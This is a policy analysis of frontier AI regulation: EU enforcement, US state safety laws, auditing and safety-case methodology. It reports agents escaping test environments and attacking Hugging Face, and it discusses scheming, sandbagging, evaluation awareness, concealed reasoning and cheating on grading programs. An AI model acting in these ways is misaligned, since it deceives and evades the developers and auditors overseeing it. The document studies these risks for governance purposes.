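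Commitment 8 covers how providers organise themselves. They must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, provide enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these requirements based on their wording and purpose, shows how they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist for assigning responsibilities.

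This gives the AI Office something to compare a company with, but most of the evidence will be inside the company. An organisation chart might show an independent risk team, while emails show that the head of sales could overrule it. The AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting tool for people with inside knowledge. The office also takes complaints from companies that build products on another company's model, although they are less likely to know how that company's risk team works.

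### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties for any model they cover.

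The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that providers had already prepared their documents and had either signed the code or found another way to comply with it.

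One set of requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another with copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about 10 companies received the first set and about 20 the second, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She added that the Commission had sent guidance on how to do outside evaluations, because the models were becoming harder to assess. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient.

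In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a press report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

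Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading makes practical sense, since an escaped model can do harm even if nobody has sold it. But whether the Act applies would then depend on the outcome of the test, which a court might not accept. If the companies win, the AI Office may be unable to penalise weak containment before release, even though the code's risk assessment covers a model's development as well as its use.

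Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

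### Should providers set their own thresholds?

CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises an argument that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of EU regulation because the authorities depend on their infrastructure and expertise. The acceptance criteria partly support this criticism. One provider might add safeguards when its model can complete half of an attack, while a competitor might wait until its model can complete nine-tenths. Both could write thorough Model Reports, and the more cautious company might lose customers.

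A company might also want to relax its safeguards because a competitor's model already poses the same danger. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the level of safety for all. The AI Office has told signatories that they can use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This limits one way of relaxing a threshold, but each company still chooses its initial threshold.

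The main argument for leaving these choices open is that an early standard could lock in immature methods. If a committee had made the hacking exam a standard test, a provider could have used it to claim a presumption of conformity long after researchers had found better tests. Committees are slow to correct such mistakes. The AI Office, by contrast, has said its views on outside evaluators may change as the field develops.

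This is a better argument for flexible methods than for letting companies choose how much risk is acceptable. The British and US nuclear regulators publish their own risk levels but give operators considerable freedom in how they do the analysis. A similar number would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody can yet reliably estimate how often a model will help someone attack a hospital. But the AI Office could set a minimum based on capability, for example by expecting strong safeguards for any model that completes a particular practice attack, and change the attack as models and tests improve.

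The Act also provides for the Commission to request harmonised standards for general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC are working on a request that covers high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether the Commission has made a separate one for general-purpose models. For now, the AI Office is filling in the details through its scoring plan for evaluators, its meetings with signatories and its guidance on outside evaluation. It can revise these without a committee vote, but a provider that follows them gets no presumption of conformity.

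## US state laws and the White House accord on frontier AI

The EU code calls for developers to match the "state of the art", though that is hard to define. US state laws on frontier AI mostly set no such minimum. They require large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025. New York has since amended its law to match, and Illinois has added compulsory audits.

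### A company's own rules, made binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

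The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", though a company that found none can report that. The others include the capability levels that would cause concern, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

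With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Only the state Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can be sued if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. It can also be sued for a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The Attorney General doesn't need a technical standard to enforce any of this, because he compares what the company wrote with what it did.

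### A strict developer and a lax one

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, publish honest frameworks that address all ten subjects. Alder promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release. Birch promises two days of testing by its own staff, after which the chief executive decides. A competitor then launches early, so Alder cuts its testing to three weeks and releases its model. Birch tests for two days and releases too.

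Alder could face a penalty for breaking its framework, although it tested for about ten times as long as Birch, which did what it promised. The Attorney General could argue that Birch's document is too thin to count as a framework, because the law defines one as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But this case would be hard to win because the law does not specify how much mitigation is enough. A case would be much easier to win if Birch had advertised its two days of testing as rigorous and independent.

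Alder could also have weakened its promise first. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, Alder could adopt a three-week rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change the following month. Leaving the old promise on its website until then might count as misleading, however. US reactor operators have less freedom, because a licence condition can require NRC approval before they change an agreed process.

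The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, whereas the EU can fine a provider at least 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the law has no rule for counting violations.

The Attorney General must also find out that Alder cut its testing. The law helps by protecting employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years.

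### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Birch could therefore publish the same weak framework in both states.

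New York differs mainly in who supervises. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and enforce parts of it, and the state Attorney General will enforce other parts. The office can also make rules, and might use this power to specify what a risk assessment must contain, as Britain's ONR does in its principles. Any such rules would have to fit a law built around disclosure, so the office may not be able to order Birch to test for four weeks. Until it makes rules, the office will measure developers against the same list of subjects and the developers' own frameworks.

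When Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Copying California's law made New York's more specific about what companies must publish, but did not set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

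The amendments also seem to have removed an audit requirement. The firm's earlier article, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists a yearly independent audit among the duties in the December text, but another law firm, Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent to Illinois's audit in the current New York law.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires a framework covering the same ten subjects as California's and a yearly audit by an outside firm. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

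Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. At Alder, an auditor would probably discover the missing week of testing even if no employee reported it.

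The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These cover how to gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not what makes a developer safe. A financial auditor uses auditing standards to decide how many invoices to sample and accounting standards to decide when a sale counts as revenue. The Illinois auditor has few standards of the second kind, so it has to use the developer's framework instead.

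Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and take only limited notes.

The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, so the officials who enforce the law may see less than the auditor did. NRC staff, by contrast, can audit an operator's full documentation. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

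This work also requires expertise, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, written when the bill passed, noted that roughly a year and a half remained to develop it.

### Who may audit or verify in California

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors of frontier developers, though it does not require those developers to be audited.

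AB 1405 sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, applied only to audits that a state law required. The final wording is broader and seems to cover a firm that Alder hires voluntarily to check whether Alder follows its SB 53 framework.

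To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists any certifications it holds, and submits a standard procedure that names the standards it uses and explains any claims that its methods are accurate. Registration does not test the auditor's competence, and the state must announce on the register that it does not endorse anyone listed. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, for example by auditing its own work or assigning someone who helped run the audited controls at the developer within the past year.

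Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The legislature evidently expected some standards to be missing. Where one is, an auditor has to rely on the procedure it submitted.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The agency must at least consider technical expertise, independence, conflicts of interest, and the ability to assess risks and identify suitable measures. Because each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, two designated organisations could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, unless the agency's criteria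 make their methods more similar.

Developers do not have to use these organisations, and the legal benefit is modest if they do. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the court, but the injured person can still argue that it missed the problem.

An early draft of SB 813 offered developers much more protection. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but without a common standard behind it. A developer could have chosen the body with the easiest tests and received the same protection as one that chose the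 hardest.

Another draft of the bill would have had a state commission write the missing standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for systems well above the minimum. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards and convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

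### The accord and other federal moves

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

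State law could give some of the accord's commitments legal force. If a developer covered by SB 53 writes them into its framework, California can penalise it for breaking them. Even if the developer leaves them out, it could violate SB 53's ban on false statements by making a materially false claim that an outside auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk.

The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation. Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI rules days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In June 2026 he issued another order, on the review of frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (2026) was still a proposal in July. No federal statute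 appears to have overridden the three state laws yet, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The state laws also allow for federal standards on one subject, incident reporting. California can designate a federal rule or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own requirements. A developer that chooses to follow the document then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, but violates California law if it fails to follow the document. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. This works much like an NRC endorsement, but the states can use it only once a suitable federal document exists.

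| Measure | Yardstick | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Ten subjects in the law and the developer's own framework | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | The same, plus any rules the new office makes | New office and Attorney General |
| SB 315 (Illinois), audits from 2028 | Ten subjects in the law and the developer's own framework | Outside auditor every year, and Attorney General |
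| AB 1405 (California), from 2029 | Industry standards where they exist | Registered auditor, if the developer has an audit |
| SB 813 (California), criteria due by 2028 | Methods the verifier proposes | Designated verifier, if the developer hires one |
| White House accord | The companies' voluntary commitments | External auditor |

### Learn first or audit first?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If ten developers publish how they test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and three later report that their tests missed something, a standards committee can see which methods to avoid, which it would have to guess if it wrote the standard first. Disclosure also starts quickly and gives every covered developer some practice writing down its reasoning before a regulator has to judge it.

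However, the public may not learn much. Developers publish redacted summaries of their assessments, and California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. For example, nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, so the definition would probably have covered the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

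Someone also has to turn companies' disclosures into standards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual changes to the definitions of who is covered, but no one has to propose minimum requirements for the frameworks. The working groups under SB 813 come closest, because they will help identify standards for verifiers.

An audit can make this gap harder to see. In Illinois, Birch's auditor could truthfully report that the company substantially complied, while Alder's reported a material deviation. A customer comparing the two summaries might buy from Birch, even though it tested for only two days. Peer reviewers of a US reactor's probabilistic risk assessment normally avoid this problem because they compare every plant with the same standard.

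AB 1405 only partly solves this problem. It requires auditors to disclose any matter within the audit's scope that they did not assess. But if the audit covers only whether Birch followed its framework, the auditor need not disclose that nobody asked whether two days were enough. It would help if states required auditors to say plainly on the first page that they did not judge how strict the framework was, and states could do this before any technical standard is ready.

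The audits are still worth having. They give an outsider access to the company's full records, which neither the public nor competitors can get, and they make broken promises much harder to hide. They could also make developers more cautious about what they promise. After a bad report, the easiest way for Alder to get a clean one next year is to reduce its promise from four weeks to three.

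## Frontier AI safety cases and the standards they lack

Without an agreed way to measure the risk from a frontier AI model, an auditor can hardly say whether two days of testing are enough. A safety case has to address that question directly. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

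### From the 2024 proposal to OpenAI's training rules

In their 2024 proposal, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer argues that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Experts choose capability "red lines", and tests show that the model stays below them. The evidence includes the experts' names, the test scripts and a report by an outside red team, a group that tries to make the system fail. Buhl and colleagues do not claim the sketch would be sound even for near-term systems. In particular, it does not establish that a model below the red lines meets the risk threshold of one in ten million a year.

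AISI began writing its own safety case sketches in 2024. Each sets out a detailed argument for one safety method, using guessed results for experiments that nobody has done. AISI has since added templates that developers can fill in for a particular system. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an undated post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, states that nobody at AISI yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so "full and correct safety cases" are not yet possible. AISI staff do not know what the main claim should be, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far test results generalise.

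Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work from the perspective of safety engineering. They think most of it starts too late, by asking whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. Their own example lists controls during development, at release and afterwards for each of two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims.

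The example draws on published research but does not show that the controls are good enough for any particular model. Feakins and colleagues mention, for instance, a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. If the remaining rate were 0.5% in ordinary use, a million tasks would include 5,000 cases of scheming, and somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

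OpenAI went further towards using safety cases on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns from its scores on tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework for its new practices.

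*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's internal checks on a training run. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

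These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release. This partly answers the objection that developers start too late, but a veto helps only if the person who holds it can tell a strong safety case from a weak one.

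### An inability argument, step by step

In an inability argument, a developer claims that its model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help an unskilled criminal shut down a water company's pumps.

The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack and how. A developer that assumes criminals write their own attack code will test the AI model's coding ability. Those tests will miss criminals who buy a stolen password and need help only with the pump controls. A standard would list the attackers and routes to consider and define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Researchers disagree even on the amount of harm. According to Feakins and colleagues, one influential paper uses thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Buhl and colleagues use tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of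 dollars.

Next, the developer needs test tasks that represent each step of the attack. If a fault in the practice network made the attack impossible, every model would look safe. A standard for test sets would therefore require proof that a skilled person can complete the tasks, as well as rules for choosing them and keeping them out of the training data.

Testers then have to draw out what the model can do. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Better instructions, software tools or extra training may raise the rate further. The missing standard would set a minimum effort, including the number of attempts and the testers' skill. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list several recurring technical questions, including whether testers have drawn out capabilities correctly.

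A model's test score may depend on how testers count cheating, such as altering the program that marks its work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

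The way testers score cheating could decide a safety case. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks legitimately, cheats on 25 and fails 35. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if testers drop those tasks, and 65% if cheating counts as success. With a red line at 50%, the inability argument works only under the first rule. That rule makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the set task, but it discards relevant evidence when a model breaks into the marking program, which takes some hacking skill. A scoring standard would have developers choose the rule before testing and also report the results under the others.

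The developer also has to allow for chance. If the model fails 60 independent attempts at the whole attack, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. Six failed attempts on each of ten practice networks would be weaker evidence, because the networks may all lack the same weakness. A statistical standard would specify the confidence level and what counts as an independent test.

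To estimate risk from a success rate, the developer needs to know how many criminals would try and how many would succeed without the model. If 200 tried each year, a 5% success rate would mean ten successful attacks a year. The developer then needs an acceptable level of risk to compare the estimate with. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

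Feakins and colleagues also point out that if analysts treat the severity of human extinction as infinite, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk, and no threshold can help. They suggest the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule that British nuclear operators follow, but someone would still have to decide when another precaution costs too much, which is a political judgement more than a technical one.

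Finally, the argument has to stay valid when the model or its software changes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. A standard would have to define how to measure improvement.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other tests.

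OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers. One reason is that models divide text into different pieces. A model that divides a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 20 predicts the passage as well as one that divides it into 150 pieces and has a perplexity of about 7. Pachocki also said perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore get much better at attacking the water company while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

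### When the argument depends on safeguards

If the model can help with the attack, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop criminals from getting that help. The steps are similar, but most of the tests are of the safeguards.

The threat model has to include a criminal's patience, money and access. A criminal who steals the model can run it without the developer's filters, so the safety case also depends on computer security. The test set consists of disguised requests, including requests in other languages and attacks split into harmless-looking questions. Developers would need a standard for choosing these requests and updating them as criminals find new disguises.

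AISI says a red team's failure to break a safeguard is good evidence only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as the team's skill and incentives. A standard for red-team effort might set the team's qualifications, hours and access to the system. Testers also need a rule for scoring partial answers, because a criminal may be able to combine three incomplete answers into a usable plan.

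Suppose the model refuses 99% of disguised requests and a separate monitor catches 95%. If the two fail independently, only one request in 2,000 gets past both. As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, the true rate is higher if they share a weakness. A monitor built from a similar model might miss the same disguises. A statistical standard would therefore need a test for shared failures as well as a confidence level.

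Even if the safeguards fail independently, a criminal who makes 3,000 different attempts has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer closes the account first. Safeguards that rarely fail on a single request may therefore still leave too much risk per attacker. An acceptable-risk standard would have to specify whether it limits risk per request or per attacker, and account for how fast the developer responds.

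The safety case can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of a social media post that shows a way around the safeguards. The incident team could consult the safety case to see whether it already allowed for this and whether the safeguards were still sufficient. A standard for updating safety cases would specify which events require new tests, and how soon the developer must restrict access if the argument no longer holds.

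OpenAI tests its containment partly by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or break through security boundaries. These models may find weaknesses that human testers miss, but if they fail, OpenAI also needs to know that they used their full capabilities.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently than in ordinary use. It might deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, which would make an inability argument look stronger than it is. It might also refuse harmful requests during the test and comply later. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track evaluation awareness and set thresholds at which it blocks further progress.

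The statistical method for British reactor software shows how much evidence could be lost if a model recognises tests. About 4,600 tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, with 99% confidence. If a model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in them because it does, only 230 tests remain as evidence, enough to support a claim of at most about one failure in 50. The testers also do not know which 230 to count, and the tests the model failed to recognise may be unusually simple. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct either problem.

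Testers can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it has recognised a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. If automated graders see such reasoning during training and penalise it, the model could also learn to hide it. OpenAI therefore advises keeping the chain of thought hidden from the graders.

Evidence other than test results can also help support a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted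 it while OpenAI staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims support the other argument Buhl and colleagues mention for powerful models, which is that a model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the second claim. The third uses records of actual work, but clean records are weak evidence if the fourth is false, because the model might have concealed an attempt.

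Six Apollo staff will spend four months on the work and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. No published standard sets out how much evidence each of the four claims needs.

### Who is writing the standards

Most finished standards concern how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and improve its procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites it among the standards that inform the company's approach. A developer could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still test a model on a practice network where no attack can succeed.

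EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard for high-risk systems, has the same limitation. Standards like these are still useful because a sound process makes it more likely that someone will discover a faulty test, even though it does not provide a method for building a good one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, which encode practices that other industries have developed over decades.

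The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also mainly about process. NIST has come closer to measurement in two drafts, one on misuse of powerful models and one on automated tests of language models, but it is unclear whether either is final. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models itself. ETSI, the third European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI. The requirements help protect a model from attack but do not measure how much the model could help someone attack others.

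The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its guidance document *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that all existing frameworks commit the developer to act, for example by restricting development or release, if a model passes a threshold without effective safeguards.

| Body | Document | Subject | Status at the end of 2026 |
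|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 42001 | Management system | Published in 2023 |
| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286 | Quality management for the AI Act | Published and cited in 2026 |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Risk management process | Published in 2023; voluntary |
| NIST | Guidance on misuse risk and automated tests | Partly methods of measurement | Issued as drafts; unclear whether final |
| ETSI | Baseline requirements for AI security | Protection of AI systems | Published |
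| Frontier Model Forum | Brief on safety frameworks | Contents of a company's framework | Published as industry guidance |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), they are basing it on the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers and investment firms.

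In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 describes plans for SAFA to support outside testing before release, write incident-reporting rules and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models. The organisers had not set membership rules either, so it was too early to say whether SAFA would have the balanced committees that consensus standards require.

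OpenAI has asked for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which it says standards could provide, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. SAFA could fill an important gap by producing these definitions. For the water company, they would include how many attacks to attempt and how to count cheating. If auditors are accredited before the definitions exist, two of them could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

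### Do safety cases suit systems this poorly understood?

Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out the whole argument helps people find weaknesses. AISI sees the wide disagreement among researchers as a reason to publish sketches now, so that others can criticize them and do the missing research.

Feakins and colleagues discuss two objections. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that good safety engineers collect evidence of risk throughout development and keep reviewing the case after release.

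This answers Bowen and colleagues well, but Greenblatt only in part. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could let its safety case become mere paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. OpenAI's dissent report addresses this danger directly, but its author also works for OpenAI and may hesitate to stop an important training run.

A more basic difficulty is that AI developers often cannot explain how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, whereas an aircraft designer can usually explain why a stronger part makes a failure less likely. A careful record of training decisions would not provide that explanation. OpenAI says the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle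 with frontier AI.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also wary of relying on lists of risks, since a developer can address every listed risk and still miss one that nobody thought to include.

Standards could improve some of the evidence without settling this dispute. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety arguments into rigid rules, but they favour industry standards for particular hazards, like the safety levels for car electronics. A committee could standardise the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the confidence level, and leave developers to make the overall argument. It could revise these rules as testing improves.

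Developers can also state in a safety case what they do not know. If a developer cannot show that its model would behave the same way outside a test, it should say so, and reviewers should conclude that the developer has not shown the model to be safe. The developer could then restrict the model, for example by giving it only to a few hundred vetted users and cutting off its internet access, and claim only that it is safe under those restrictions. The developer would need evidence that the restrictions worked, but it would not have to predict how the model would behave with millions of unvetted users.

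## A worked example of regulatory reliance on a frontier AI safety case

In the following example, the developer, Cedar, and the agency reviewing its safety case are invented, but the main evidence comes from a real trial.

Cedar wants to release a new AI model to the public in early 2027. Cedar makes an inability argument, claiming that the model gives novices no substantial help with dangerous laboratory work. It relies on a published trial of older models and argues that the new model is similar to them, but it hasn't tested the new model on novices. The agency can block the release, a power that some of the proposals described below would create.

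### What the trial did and found

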